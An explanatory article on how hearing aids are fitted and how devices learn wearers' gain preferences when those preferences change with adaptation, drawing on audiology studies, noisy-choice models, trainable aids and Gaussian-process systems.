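# Learning what users want when their preferences shift as they adapt to the system: the case of hearing aids

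## How hearing aids are fitted and why wearers' preferences matter

A hearing aid picks up sound through a microphone, amplifies it and plays it into the ear canal. An audiologist usually sets how much it amplifies soft and loud sounds at different pitches based on a hearing test, then adjusts those settings according to what the wearer reports. Some newer devices learn settings from the wearer's own choices. In both cases, the wearer is still getting used to the sound while her preferences are being learned, and they may change as she adapts. Recommender systems and AI assistants raise the same difficulty, but it is easier to study in hearing aids because much of what a wearer wants can be expressed in decibels, which researchers can measure again months later.

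### From hearing test to prescription

The hearing test measures a person's thresholds, the softest tones they can detect at several frequencies from about 250 hertz (Hz), a low pitch, to about 8000 Hz, a high one. The audiologist plots the thresholds on a chart called an audiogram. Pitch rises from left to right and sound level, in decibels (dB), increases downwards, so a lower point means worse hearing. Each added 10 dB is a tenfold increase in sound power, and 0 dB is roughly the softest tone that young adults with normal hearing can detect. In an example from University Hospitals Sussex's *How to Read Your hearing Test Results* (2026), the right ear's threshold at 250 Hz is 30 dB, a mild loss. Many people lose more hearing at high pitches. Low-pitched vowels still sound loud to them, but consonants such as s, f, th and k sound muffled, according to UCSF's *How to Read Your Audiogram*.

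Gain is the level of the sound leaving the aid minus the level of the sound entering it. If a 50 dB sound leaves at 75 dB, the gain is 25 dB. An aid that added 25 dB to every sound would be very unpleasant to wear, because an ear with inner-ear damage misses soft sounds but hears loud ones almost normally. Above the damaged ear's threshold, loudness grows faster than normal, and at about 90 to 100 dB sounds seem nearly as loud as they would to a healthy ear, as Moore (2026) explains in *Hearing Aids*. The range between "barely audible" and "too loud" is therefore narrower. According to *Assistive Hearing Technology for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Spoken Language Learners*, a healthy ear has a range of about 120 dB, and speech from different talkers can span 60 dB or more.

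Modern aids deal with this by compression, which gives soft sounds more gain than loud ones. The compression ratio is the change in input level divided by the change in output level. Suppose the 50 dB sound gets 25 dB of gain and comes out at 75 dB, while an 80 dB sound gets only 10 dB and comes out at 90 dB. The input has risen by 30 dB and the output by 15 dB, so the ratio is 2. The aid does this separately in each frequency band because the hearing loss differs from band to band. The "setting" of a hearing aid is therefore a table of gains by frequency and input level, and when a wearer complains that the aid is too loud, it isn't clear which of those gains she means.

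A prescription is a formula that fills in this table from the thresholds. *Hearing aids* (Hoppe and Hesse, 2017) says the target is to make up for only about half the hearing loss, with corrections that depend on frequency. One widely used formula, NAL-NL2, comes from the National Acoustic Laboratories (NAL) in Australia. According to *Effectiveness of hearing aid provision for severe hearing loss*, it first finds the gain at each frequency that maximizes predicted speech understanding. It then estimates how loud the result would seem to the wearer, and cuts the overall gain if that is louder than what a person with normal hearing would experience in the same situation. It also allows for whether the wearer has used a hearing aid before.

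The calculation does not account for her own taste. *Research QuickTakes Volume 2* (Taylor and Mueller, 2023), a course text sponsored by the manufacturer Signia, reports that in the data behind NAL-NL2, preferred gain varies between people with a standard deviation of about 5 dB. Roughly a third of wearers would then want a gain more than 5 dB away from the average. The formulas also differ. Hearing Review (2015) published measurements of manufacturers' own first settings for the same audiogram. The highest and lowest were almost 20 dB apart in 1998 and around 10 dB apart in 2013. People with normal hearing perceive a 10 dB increase as roughly a doubling of loudness, so the sound a new wearer first hears depends a good deal on which brand she tries.

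### A new wearer's first months

Joan, an invented wearer, is 70 and has never used a hearing aid. Her hearing thresholds are 20 dB at 500 Hz and 60 dB at 4000 Hz. She can follow conversation at her kitchen table but not in a café. The audiologist asks where she most needs to hear, enters her thresholds into the manufacturer's software and marks her as an inexperienced user. At 4000 Hz, a gain of half her hearing loss would be 30 dB, before the formula's corrections.

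Marking her as inexperienced lowers that figure. NAL-NL2 takes off 3 dB for a first-time wearer, and manufacturers' new-user settings took off a median of 5 to 6 dB at most frequencies in measurements published by Hearing Review. Some manufacturers' devices then raise the gain automatically, typically over a month. *Do new hearing aid users prefer less low-frequency, high-frequency, or overall gain* (Keidser, O'Brien and colleagues, 2006) describes the widespread belief among clinicians behind this reduction, which is that new wearers prefer less gain and will get used to more. The practice can go well beyond the formula. In a study from mainland China, *Characteristics of Older Adults Seeking Hearing Aids for the First Time*, 87.2% of those trying hearing aids received less gain than prescribed. So when Joan leaves the clinic, her aid's settings already reflect a forecast of how her preferences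 will change. Suppose the aid gives her 25 dB at 4000 Hz. The audiologist checks this with a probe in the ear canal and sends her home to try it.

Some weeks later she returns and says that paper crackles, she can hear her own footsteps on carpet, and everything sounds "too sharp". This complaint was among the three most common fitting problems in a one-month trial that Taylor and Mueller describe, although the formula used in that trial tends to give more high-frequency gain than others do. In *Hearing Aid Troubleshooting Based on Patients' Descriptions*, Jenstad, Van Tasell and Ewert (2003) surveyed audiologists to compile a vocabulary of 40 such descriptions, then asked fitting experts how they would respond to them. The field still has no widely accepted method for making these fine adjustments, as Tasnim, Ni and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches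 for the Personalization of Amplification*.

The audiologist can turn down the high frequencies or advise Joan to wait. *The perceptual limitations of troubleshooting hearing-aids based on patients' descriptions* reports that clinicians routinely turn them down. This has merit because a wearer who dislikes the sound may stop wearing the aid. Hoppe and Hesse accept that most people do not at first tolerate the amplification they need.

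The case for waiting rests partly on a small set of loudness ratings. Taylor and Mueller report a study in which new and experienced wearers rated everyday soft sounds on a seven-point scale, where young adults with normal hearing answer about 2. Experienced wearers reached 2 within a week of getting new aids. New wearers still answered about 4 after a month, as if soft sounds were of average loudness, and came close to 2 only at eight weeks. Taylor and Mueller also cite an Australian study of 160 people, in which those with gain for soft speech close to the NAL target were more satisfied than those with less gain. Neither finding settles Joan's case. The loudness ratings don't show which setting a wearer would choose, and the satisfied people in the Australian study may have been near the target because they tolerated it from the start.

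Suppose the audiologist turns the aid down to 20 dB and Joan is content with it in month three. The change may have been a success, but nobody knows whether she would have come to prefer 25 dB if she had kept that setting.

### Acclimatization and gain adaptation

"You'll get used to it" can mean that Joan will hear better with the aid, or that she will come to want a different amount of gain. Researchers have separate terms for these two changes but have not always distinguished between them.

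Acclimatization is an improvement in hearing performance over weeks or months of aided listening, beyond what practice at the test explains. The idea goes back to a study of four people that Stuart Gatehouse published in 1992. *Acclimatisation and Auditory Deprivation as Explanations for Changes in Speech Identification Abilities*, his shorter account from 1990, describes the method. All four people had similar hearing loss in both ears. Gatehouse fitted an aid to one ear of each person, chosen at random, and left the other ear unaided. Before the fitting, and at nine visits over the following 12 weeks, he tested how well they identified single words in noise. He did much of the testing over headphones, so he could play speech to each ear with or without the aid's frequency response, at an ordinary or amplified level.

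In the fitted ear, scores rose for speech processed as the aid would process it and fell for ordinary unaided speech. When Gatehouse tested the other ear with the aid in it, scores there did not rise, so growing skill at the test is a poor explanation for the gain. He also compared the aid's high-frequency emphasis with a flat response at the same overall level. The emphasis gave no advantage on the day of fitting but a marked one after 6 to 12 weeks. A clinic that compared the two responses on the first day would have had no reason to choose the one that later worked better for these people. Gatehouse concluded that the result cast doubt on short-term methods of selecting hearing aids.

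The study had only four participants, chosen for being reliable and motivated, and the growth in benefit was clear in three of them and borderline in the fourth. Gatehouse measured benefit as the aided score minus the unaided score, and this difference grew both because the fitted ear did better with the aid and because it did worse without it. A device's measured benefit can therefore grow partly because its user has become less able to do without it.

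In a later systematic review, *Auditory acclimatization in new adult hearing aid users*, Wentzel, Swanepoel and colleagues argue that a study needs a baseline, repeated measurements and a control group to show acclimatization, which is more than Gatehouse's design provided. The controlled studies they collected had conflicting results on whether acclimatization occurs.

Gain adaptation is a change in a wearer's preferred gain with hearing aid experience. The term became confused with "acclimatization" in the late 1990s, when manufacturers began to put steps by that name into their fitting software. According to Hearing Review, "acclimatization" first meant better performance with the settings unchanged, then came to cover both new wearers' getting used to amplification in general and the software's reduced starting gain. Testing for gain adaptation takes a different kind of study from Gatehouse's.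 In *Variation in preferred gain with experience for hearing-aid users*, for example, Keidser, O'Brien and colleagues measured the gain that 50 new wearers preferred in daily life at one, four and 13 months, and compared them with 26 experienced wearers. Speech scores would not have shown which gain the wearers preferred. Joan might understand more at 25 dB in month three and still dislike it, or come to like it without understanding any more.

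### Why the same person answers differently later

Suppose Joan compares 20 dB and 25 dB on the day of her fitting and picks 20, then compares them again in month three and picks 25. This could happen in at least four ways.

Her preference may not have changed. If the two settings sound much alike to her, she may be close to guessing, and she could guess the other way on another day. Response noise is this variation in answers to the same question when the underlying preference hasn't changed. Asking her about the same pair several times in one sitting would give some idea of how much noise there is.

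She may hear better, now making out consonants at the 25 dB setting that she could not use at first. She still wants the aid to help her follow people in cafés, but the best setting for that has changed. A speech test can detect this improvement if the settings are held fixed and there is a control group.

The sound may have stopped bothering her. Her speech scores have not changed, but crackling paper sounds ordinary to her again. Of the four possibilities, this is the closest to a change of taste. It is hard to prove, because a flat speech score may mean that the test was too coarse to detect a small improvement.

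Her expectations may also have changed, because the audiologist told her that sharpness fades and that more gain would help, and she listens with that in mind. Wentzel and colleagues list expectations among the things that bias wearers' reports, and warn that such reports make it hard to separate acclimatization from general adjustment or other psychological causes. The effect can be strong. In one trial that Taylor and Mueller describe, most participants preferred an aid labelled "digital" to the same aid labelled "conventional". Researchers can isolate the effect by changing what they tell people about the device without changing how it sounds.

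Several of these explanations can apply to the same answer, and they call for different responses. If the answer is noisy, the audiologist has reason to ask again. If the wearer's performance is still improving, she has reason to wait before finalizing the setting, and if the wearer's liking has changed, she has reason to update it. If expectations shaped the answer, she has mostly recorded her own advice. A study that finds wearers choosing more gain after three months is therefore informative only to the extent that it can tell these explanations apart.

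### A system that changes the person it learns from

The problem can arise in any system that infers what a person wants from her choices and acts on the inference. The system's action becomes part of her experience, which shapes her next choices. In Joan's case, the audiologist reduces the gain after she complains, she hears softer consonants for three months, and the audiologist then acts on her next answer. The loop can also affect a whole population. NAL built its newest prescription, NAL-NL3 (2025), with machine learning on millions of past fittings. If the starting settings in those fittings influenced where wearers ended up, the new formula may pass some of that influence on to people who have never worn an aid.

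Most methods of learning from choices leave out the loop. They make what can be called the static-preference assumption, that one fixed preference lies behind all of a user's answers. One of the systems that Tasnim and colleagues review plays a wearer pairs of sounds, asks which is better each time, and uses her answers to find the combination of compression ratios she most prefers. The assumption is useful because it lets a system treat disagreement between answers as noise and average it out. It does little harm over a single afternoon, but over three months it can produce badly wrong estimates. If Joan wants 20 dB in her first week and 25 dB in her twelfth, and the system collects equal numbers of answers at both times, the average is 22.5 dB, which she wanted at neither time. More answers in the same proportions will only increase the statistical confidence in that figure. Giving recent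 answers more weight would bring the estimate closer to 25 dB, but it would also make the estimate more sensitive to noise. It still wouldn't show whether Joan would have come to want 25 dB with a different aid or a different first setting.

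## How consistent a single listening judgement is

When an audiologist changes the gain, says a few words and asks whether that sounds better, the wearer will usually answer, and may do so even if she could not hear the change. How much to trust her answer depends partly on how large a change must be for people to hear it, and how much larger it must be for them to prefer one setting to the other.

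### Hearing a change and preferring it

The just noticeable difference is the smallest change a listener can reliably detect. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer (2019), in *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech*, measured it in 41 people with hearing loss by playing them sentences with and without extra gain and asking whether the two sounded the same. When the extra gain covered a single octave (a doubling of frequency), the median just noticeable difference was 6.7 dB around 1000 Hz and 9.6 dB around 4000 Hz. When the gain increased at all frequencies together, about 2 dB was enough. A change in a narrow band is hard to hear in speech because the band contains little sound for much of a sentence.

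People can notice a change without minding it, so the same two researchers brought back 32 of these listeners to find out how large a change has to be before they prefer one version to the other. These 32 had a median of 9.5 years' experience with hearing aids. Over headphones, they heard short sentences, typically five words long, in two versions. One version had the gain of the listener's own hearing aid, or a formula's gain if there was no aid to measure. The other had either the same gain or 4, 8 or 12 dB more or less in a low, middle or high band. The listener answered "better", "worse" or "no different", and judged each change ten times within the hour.

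The researchers defined the preference threshold as the change at which a listener answered "better" or "worse" 55% of the time. These are the medians for the 32 listeners:

| Band | Just noticeable increase | Preference threshold, increase | Preference threshold, decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 500 Hz) | 3.7 dB | 5.3 dB | 4.3 dB |
| Middle (1000 to 2000 Hz) | 3.8 dB | 6.3 dB | 8.1 dB |
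| High (4000 Hz and above) | 6.8 dB | 9.0 dB | 12.0 dB |

An increase had to be about 2 dB larger than the just noticeable difference before people preferred one version. The two measures were not significantly correlated, so listeners who were good at detecting changes did not necessarily form preferences about smaller ones. One reason may be that the researchers deliberately didn't tell listeners whether to judge by comfort or clarity, so a listener could have gone by comfort on one trial and clarity on the next.

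These thresholds are large compared with the changes that matter in Joan's case. Her audiologist took 5 dB off the high frequencies. When the researchers took 4 dB off the high band, all 32 listeners consistently answered "no different". If Joan had compared 25 dB and 20 dB on a short sentence in the clinic and said which she preferred, she might well have been guessing. But she complained after wearing the aid for some weeks, which is a different kind of evidence that a test with five-word sentences cannot assess.

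The researchers called a listener's judgement of a change reliable if at least seven of her ten answers were identical. Random choice among the three answers would meet this standard about 6% of the time. On average, listeners judged 65% of the changes reliably, including those they consistently called "no different". Some changes were easy to judge, such as a 12 dB cut in the low band, which 94% of listeners reliably called "worse". Half of the listeners reliably called a 12 dB boost in the same band "better" and a quarter reliably called it "worse", so at least some of the disagreement between people came from real differences in taste.

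Listeners' descriptions were much less dependable than their preferences. After each "better" or "worse", the listener chose from six descriptions, such as "muffled", "hollow" and "tinny", or answered that none of them fitted. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, listeners scored 0.25 for their preferences and 0.01 for their words. They used "more muffled" for cuts in every band and for some boosts too. Individual listeners chose words reliably for only 46% of the changes. "Sharp" and "tinny" made up about 70% of the complaints when the middle or high band went up, but listeners also used them when the low band went down. So when Joan says that everything sounds "too sharp", the audiologist can't tell whether she needs less high-frequency gain or more low-frequency gain, even though "sharp" is one of the more informative words.

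### Longer samples of speech

The sentences in that experiment lasted less than two and a half seconds, but an audiologist may talk for longer. Whitmer, Caswell-Midwinter and Naylor (2021), in *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments*, therefore repeated it with a Sherlock Holmes story read by an actor. Their 29 listeners, most of whom had taken part before, heard two consecutive segments of the story, each lasting 2, 4 or 6 seconds. The second segment had 6 or 12 dB more or less gain in one band, or the same gain as the first.

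The median share of changes that a listener judged reliably rose from 67% with 2-second segments to 75% with 4-second segments, and stayed at 75% with 6-second segments. Preference thresholds kept falling after 4 seconds, but more slowly. For boosts in the low band, the average threshold fell from 5.5 dB at 2 seconds to 3.9 dB at 4 seconds and 3.0 dB at 6 seconds. For boosts in the high band, it fell from 9.4 to 7.8 to 6.5 dB. But for cuts in the high band, which is what Joan's audiologist made, it stayed at around 12 dB at all three lengths.

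The trials with no change in gain measure response noise most directly. In 16% of them, listeners still called the second segment better or worse than the first. In the earlier experiment, which played the same sentence twice, the figure was 6%. Whitmer and colleagues attribute the increase to the two segments containing different speech. The same thing can happen in a clinic, where the audiologist adjusts the aid mid-conversation and the wearer may be judging a change in the audiologist's voice rather than the adjustment.

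Whitmer and colleagues doubt that segments longer than 6 seconds would make judgements much more consistent, because memory is limited and the listener has to remember the first sound while judging the second. They suggest that letting wearers adjust the aid themselves may work better.

### Letting wearers turn the controls

In a self-adjustment study, the wearer turns a control until she likes what she hears, and researchers check whether she chooses the same setting when she repeats the task. Hornsby and Mueller (2008), in *User Preference and Reliability of Bilateral Hearing Aid Gain Adjustments*, had 16 people with two hearing aids adjust the gain for comfort and clarity. On average, their settings were close to the NAL-NL1 prescription, although some preferred more gain and some less. Some participants also gave one ear more gain than the other, but these mismatches often changed from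 trial to trial, so they probably did not reflect a real preference for different gain in each ear.

The most detailed figures come from *Self-Adjusted Amplification Parameters Produce Large Between-Subject Variability and Preserve Speech Intelligibility* (Nelson, Perry and colleagues, 2018). Thirty people with mild to moderate hearing loss, 12 of them new to hearing aids, listened to a woman's voice in quiet or in simulated restaurant noise. Each used a handheld device that worked like a hearing aid and had two on-screen wheels. One wheel changed the gain in all bands at once, and the other traded low frequencies against high ones. The researchers asked them to make the voice as clear as possible, twice in every condition.

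The two settings differed on average by 5.6 dB in the low frequencies and 6.9 dB in the high frequencies. About 55% of repeats fell within 5 dB of the first setting and 81% within 10 dB. Settings varied far more between people, over a range of about 40 dB. Some listeners chose 10 to 15 dB more than their NAL-NL2 prescription and others chose 20 to 25 dB less. Nelson and colleagues concluded that individuals have consistent preferences, and a difference of 6 or 7 dB does look small next to a 40 dB spread.

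This variation is a much bigger problem for someone trying to follow one wearer over time. The 3 dB that NAL-NL2 takes off for a first-time wearer is less than half the average difference between two high-frequency settings that the same person made under the same conditions. If Joan chose 20 dB one day and 25 dB three months later, the change would be no larger than many that Nelson and colleagues saw without months of adaptation in between. In one trial, one of their listeners turned the high frequencies down so far that they could understand very little speech. The same listener chose 16.6 dB more in the repeat, so a device that had saved the first setting would have served them badly.

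Perry, Nelson and Van Tasell (2019), in *Listener Factors Explain Little Variability in Self-Adjusted Hearing Aid Gain*, tested whether the differences between these same 30 people could be explained by age, gender, hearing thresholds, experience with hearing aids, tolerance of noise, the acoustics of the ear canal or the time spent adjusting. Listener factors accounted for at most 10% of the variation in how far people moved from the prescription. People with less than two years' experience chose about 5 dB less high-frequency gain than the others, but they also had milder hearing losses, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. If the usual facts about a patient predict so little, the only way to learn what a particular person wants is to ask her or watch what she does. Watching can be quick, since an adjustment took less than a minute on average.

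There are two reasons for caution about how consistent these listeners were. Every trial began at the listener's own NAL-NL2 setting, so anyone who tends to stop near the starting point will produce two similar settings even without a stable preference. Van Tasell, who worked on both papers, also had a commercial interest because she worked for Bose, which supplied the equipment.

### Why the two methods seem to disagree

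Wearers seem rather unreliable when they compare short sentences, but consistent when they adjust the settings themselves. Much of this difference comes from the size and frequency range of the changes. In the sentence tests, the change was at most 12 dB and affected one band. Nelson's listeners could change the gain by several tens of decibels, and their loudness wheel changed all nine of the device's compression channels together. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer found that people can hear a much smaller change when it affects all frequencies.

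The freedom to search also matters. A person with a wheel can overshoot, come back and listen again while the speech continues. She can ignore small differences and look for the region where the speech starts to sound wrong. In a sentence test, the experimenter chooses both options, and many of the pairs present a choice the listener would never otherwise have needed to make.

The number of bands also affects the reported figures. According to *Feasibility of hearing aid gain self-adjustment using speech recognition*, two runs of a procedure that estimated gain separately in six bands differed by roughly 10 to 20 dB in most conditions. When the researchers averaged the six bands into two, as Nelson and colleagues had done, the differences fell to 5.4 and 5.9 dB. Averaging partly cancels errors in neighbouring bands. The researchers cite Nelson's results as an example of large variability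 within a person, although Nelson and colleagues describe the same results as consistent.

The numbers from the two methods are fairly close. If people seldom prefer one setting to another until the two differ by 4 to 12 dB, someone turning a wheel has little reason to stop at the same point twice, so repeats that differ by 6 or 7 dB are unsurprising. Listeners didn't need a precise setting to understand speech either. When 17 of Nelson's listeners took a speech test, their scores with their own setting and with the prescription were within 10 percentage points of each other in over 80% of cases.

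Even with a larger contrast between sounds and free switching, some listeners have no clear preference. *Sound Preference Predicts Real-Life Hearing Aid Preference* (Lelic, Marmel and Balling, 2026) states that up to 40% of listeners show clear and systematic preferences between hearing aid sound designs, which differ in how the aid processes sound and not only in gain. It is a white paper by the hearing aid manufacturer WSA, and all three researchers work for WSA or ORCA Labs. Even if the figure is right, at least 60% of listeners have no clear preference, and a system that recorded a preferred design for each of them would mostly record noise.

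Lelic and colleagues also tested whether such preferences last. Seventeen people who had shown a preference in a clinic listening test took home both types of aid and alternated between them daily for two weeks. Fifteen chose the type they had preferred in the test. However, the participants knew which aid matched their test result, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced their choices. This weakens the evidence that a short test can predict a later choice. One of the two exceptions had previously worn the same brand as the aid they chose, so familiarity may have counted for more than the test result.

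### A model of noisy choice

The standard way to describe answers like these is to suppose that each option has a fixed value to the person and that her impression of it varies a little each time. She picks whichever seems better at that moment. In a common version of the model, the probability that she picks option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b) / s))

where a and b are the values of the two options to her and s is the amount of noise. If the options are equally good, the probability is 50%. If A's advantage equals s, it is 73%, and if the advantage is three times s, it is 95%. Nothing in the formula is specific to sound, and it can equally describe people who change their answers when researchers repeat a moral question.

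The model explains how someone can have a strong preference and still give inconsistent answers. Suppose Joan likes 22.5 dB best, and likes a setting less the further it is above or below that. She will choose at random between 20 and 25 dB, because both are 2.5 dB from her favourite, but she may choose 22.5 dB over 35 dB every time. Her consistency therefore depends on which pairs the audiologist offers, and a figure such as 65% or 75% describes the set of comparisons as much as the listener.

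Repeating a comparison helps when the answers are noisy. Suppose Joan slightly prefers 20 dB to 25 dB, so that she picks it 65% of the time. (This is different from the 65% of changes that listeners judged reliably in the sentence experiment.) If the audiologist asks once, there is a 35% chance of recording the wrong preference. Asking five times and going with the majority gives the right one about 76% of the time. With 15 answers this rises to about 89%, and reaching 95% takes nearly 30. If her preference is weaker and she picks the better setting only 55% of the time, the majority of 15 answers is correct only about 65% of the time. The mistake would then matter little to her, since she barely prefers one setting to the other.

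Few people would sit through 30 comparisons of the same pair of settings, and a hearing aid has many gains to set. Some experimental systems therefore use a statistical method called a Gaussian process to apply what they learn from one comparison to similar settings. Trainable hearing aids, which learn from adjustments in daily life, also depend on the wearer preferring similar settings in similar places. Walravens, Keidser and Hickson describe this requirement in *Consistency of Hearing Aid Setting Preference in Simulated Real-World Environments*.

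Nelson's data suggest that averaging settings made over a short period gives a more consistent measure than a single setting. Single settings correlated at 0.64 with their repeats. Each person's average of eight settings at one moderate noise level correlated at around 0.9 with their average at another. If the random errors in the settings are independent, averaging eight of them should raise a correlation of 0.64 to about 0.93.

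Kursun, Shola and colleagues (2025) tested repetition more directly in *Variability of self-adjusted gain characteristics*, in which twenty older adults with hearing loss each made 30 adjustments within one procedure. If a person's preference is fixed and her errors are independent, the uncertainty in her average setting should shrink with the square root of the number of adjustments, so four times as many adjustments should halve it. For most participants it shrank at close to that rate or slightly more slowly. The slower rate could mean that successive adjustments were not fully independent, perhaps because people remembered their last setting, or that their preferences shifted a little within the session. Settings varied least at 1000 and 2000 Hz and most at 4000 and 8000 Hz, so a system would need more answers to learn what someone wants in the high frequencies, where Joan's complaint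 probably lies.

Over months, the calculation changes if the preference moves. Suppose Joan picks 20 dB over 25 dB 65% of the time in her first week, and by month three picks 25 dB 65% of the time. Fifteen answers from either period would give the right majority for that period with 89% probability. If a device pools all 30, the expected result is 15 votes for each setting. Under a model with one fixed preference, that result would be evidence that she is indifferent between the two, or that her answers are very noisy, even though she had a preference in both periods. To tell the difference, the device has to keep the dates of the answers. If she were indifferent, her votes for 25 dB would be spread evenly across both periods, but here about two thirds of them would come from month three.

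## Devices that learn settings from the wearer's choices

A learning hearing aid has to turn a limited number of noisy choices into settings that the wearer will use every day. Trainable aids record her volume and tone adjustments and move their default settings towards them. Other systems ask her to compare pairs of settings and use a statistical model to choose the next pair, or try to find the preset she likes best from a short list. In trials lasting up to a few weeks, many people preferred the resulting settings to prescribed ones. But these methods generally assume that the wearer's preferences stay the same, which is a problem if she is still adapting.

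### Trainable hearing aids

Suppose Joan turns down the treble in cafés. A trainable aid stores each adjustment along with measurements of the sound around her. After enough adjustments, it turns the treble down by itself when it detects similar noise. Keidser, Convery and Dillon (2007), in *Potential Users and Perception of a Self-Adjustable and Trainable Hearing Aid*, call such a device "fully trained" when it predicts her preferences accurately and she no longer needs to adjust it by hand. They expect it to keep refining its predictions as long as she keeps adjusting it. But the term implies that the aid eventually has nothing left to learn, which is true only if her preferences have stopped changing.

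*Trainable Hearing Aids in Practice* (Walravens, 2019) describes an early prototype with a dial and a voting button. The wearer turned the dial until she liked the sound, then pressed the button to vote for it. The dial first changed the volume, then the balance between the middle frequencies and the rest, then the balance between low and high frequencies. After each vote, the device stored the gains she had chosen in three frequency bands and the signal-to-noise ratio, or how far the sound she wanted to hear rose above the noise. Once it had enough votes, it estimated how her preferred gain varied with the signal-to-noise ratio and began adjusting the gain as her surroundings changed.

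In *The design and evaluation of a hearing aid with trainable amplification parameters*, Zakis, Dillon and McDermott (2007) gave 18 people a prototype hearing aid, which they trained for one to four weeks. It started from NAL-NL1 settings that a clinic had adjusted for each person. Thirteen of them then spent a week comparing these starting settings with their trained ones in daily life, without knowing which was which. Nine voted for the trained settings significantly more often, one voted for the starting settings and three had no clear preference. The trained settings also included noise suppression, which the starting settings lacked. Eight people repeated the comparison with it switched off, and this made no significant difference for seven of them. This is good evidence that people can improve on a clinic's fitting, although a one-week comparison can't show whether they would still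 have preferred the same settings months later. All three researchers are inventors on a patent for trainable aids.

Manufacturers began selling trainable aids in 2006. Some early models learned only the volume at switch-on, using the average of the wearer's past volume changes. A later version from Siemens, SoundLearning 2.0, learns separately in four frequency bands and six kinds of surroundings, such as quiet, music and speech in noise. If the wearer keeps turning soft sounds up, it raises the gain for soft sounds without changing the maximum output.

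Keidser and Alamudi (2013), in *Real-Life efficacy and reliability of training a hearing aid*, tested a device of this kind with 26 people whose median age was 79. Participants wore the NAL-NL2 prescription for three weeks, trained the aid for another three, and then compared their trained settings with the prescription for two weeks. Ricketts (2013), in *Vanderbilt Audiology's Journal Club*, reports that they were experienced wearers, so the trial gives little evidence of how training works for someone like Joan. Of the 18 who followed the instructions and trained the aid, eight preferred the trained settings, two preferred the prescription and eight had no preference. The eight without a preference had changed the settings little during training, so they were comparing two very similar sounds. The two who preferred the prescription had moved further from it than the others, so a large adjustment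 isn't always a sign of a strong preference.

Keidser and Alamudi then reset the aids, and 19 people trained them again. For 12 of them, the second set of changes correlated significantly with the first. Ten people gave usable answers about which settings they preferred after both rounds, and six of these gave the same answer both times. Three went from preferring the trained settings to having no preference, and one switched from the prescription to the trained settings. First-time adaptation can't explain these changes in experienced wearers, so designers should expect some of a device's results to change even when the wearer is used to amplification.

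Ricketts also reports that Keidser and Alamudi advise clinicians to switch the training off if a satisfied wearer has barely changed the settings, so that she doesn't alter them by accident. That is sensible for someone with stable preferences, but doing it in Joan's sixth week could lock in her settings before she has finished adapting.

Walravens tested training with 23 people who, as in clinical practice, were not reminded to make adjustments. The study had government funding and used aids lent by the manufacturer Sivantos. After two weeks, half of those who had made adjustments had settings that differed from the prescription, and after six weeks 61% did. The people with trained settings had no better results from their aids than the others. In a laboratory study of 52 people, Walravens found that more of them had consistent preferences when the settings differed a lot and when the surroundings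 were simple. Training may therefore be least reliable in complicated surroundings, where wearers most need help.

Some training algorithms record the settings only when the wearer makes an adjustment, while others record them at regular intervals. Recording at intervals could make an aid slow to respond to a change in preference. If a wearer can't be bothered to adjust the control all day, the aid may count those hours as evidence that she likes the current settings.

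Smartphones let a device take more of the wearer's surroundings into account. HALIC (Aldaz, Puria and Leifer, 2016) learned when to switch on directional microphones and noise reduction, based on the wearer's location and the level and type of sound. It counted how often the wearer had preferred each feature on or off in each context. *Personalizing over-the-counter hearing aids using pairwise comparisons* (Vyas, Brummet and colleagues, 2021) reports that HALIC could learn the correct settings from about 200 comparisons over four weeks. Seven of its 15 users then preferred the trained settings, one preferred the untrained ones and seven had no preference. A count gives old and new choices the same weight. If a wearer had chosen "on" 100 times and then changed her mind, she would have to choose "off" 100 times just to even the count.

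### Choosing which settings to compare

Wearers may not make enough adjustments to train an aid, so some systems learn from their answers to questions instead. SoundSense Learn, a feature of Widex's smartphone app, adjusts the gain in three frequency bands, with 13 steps in each. That makes 2,197 possible settings and more than 2.4 million pairs, yet the wearer makes at most 24 comparisons. The app needs so few because it uses a Gaussian process, as Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound*.

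A Gaussian process keeps two numbers for every setting: an estimate of how much the wearer likes it, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. An answer about one gain, x, also changes the estimate for another gain, x′, by an amount that depends on how similar they are. Ni, Lobarinas and Kehtarnavaz (2024), in *Efficient Personalization of Amplification in Hearing Aids via Multiband Bayesian Machine Learning*, measure similarity as

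k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2λ)

where λ controls how quickly it fades with distance. If λ is 9, two gains 3 dB apart have a similarity of 0.61, and two gains 9 dB apart have a similarity of 0.01. If Joan says she likes 20 dB, the estimate for 23 dB therefore rises too, but the estimate for 29 dB hardly changes. The formula contains no dates. If a system kept her answer for six months, it would count as much as one she gave today.

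SoundSense Learn begins with a random pair of settings. The wearer indicates which she prefers and by how much, and the app updates its estimates. It then chooses the next pair by expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a setting might beat the best one so far. Suppose the best setting so far, A, has a score of 5. B has an estimated score of 4.8, give or take 0.1, and C has an estimated score of 4, give or take 2. B has the higher estimate, but its expected improvement is less than 0.001 because it has almost no chance of being much better than A. C's expected improvement is about 0.4, so C is the better one to try. The comparisons end when the wearer is satisfied or when more are unlikely to help. She can then save the result as a program without changing the aid's default settings.

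In an early test with music, eight of ten people reached settings that they preferred to their aid's baseline settings in blind comparisons. For the other two, the system never converged on a setting, which Balling and colleagues interpret as a lack of systematic preferences. Two later laboratory studies each had 20 participants, according to Tasnim and colleagues. In both, people rated the sound quality of their personalized settings higher than the baseline, but comfort was significantly better in only one study and speech was no clearer in either. These tests took one or two sessions, so they measure what people liked at the time. Balling and her co-authors all worked for Widex or its parent company, WS Audiology.

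Balling and colleagues assume that the wearer has an "internal preference function" for her current surroundings, and they treat unstable preferences as noise. This is reasonable for a session of 24 comparisons. But if Joan saves a café program in her second week and never repeats the comparisons, she will still have that program in her sixth month, even if her preferences have changed.

Ni and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by treating the frequency bands as independent. Their system has eight gain levels in each of five bands, or 32,768 possible settings, but it needs only 28 comparisons because each answer updates all five bands. The comparisons took less than ten minutes, whereas the group's previous method took about an hour. In a later session, all eight participants preferred their personalized settings to those from DSLv5, another prescription formula, choosing them six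 times as often on average. They recognized words equally well with both. Ni and colleagues suggest asking for more comparisons if greater accuracy is needed, but that works only if the wearer's preference stays the same throughout.

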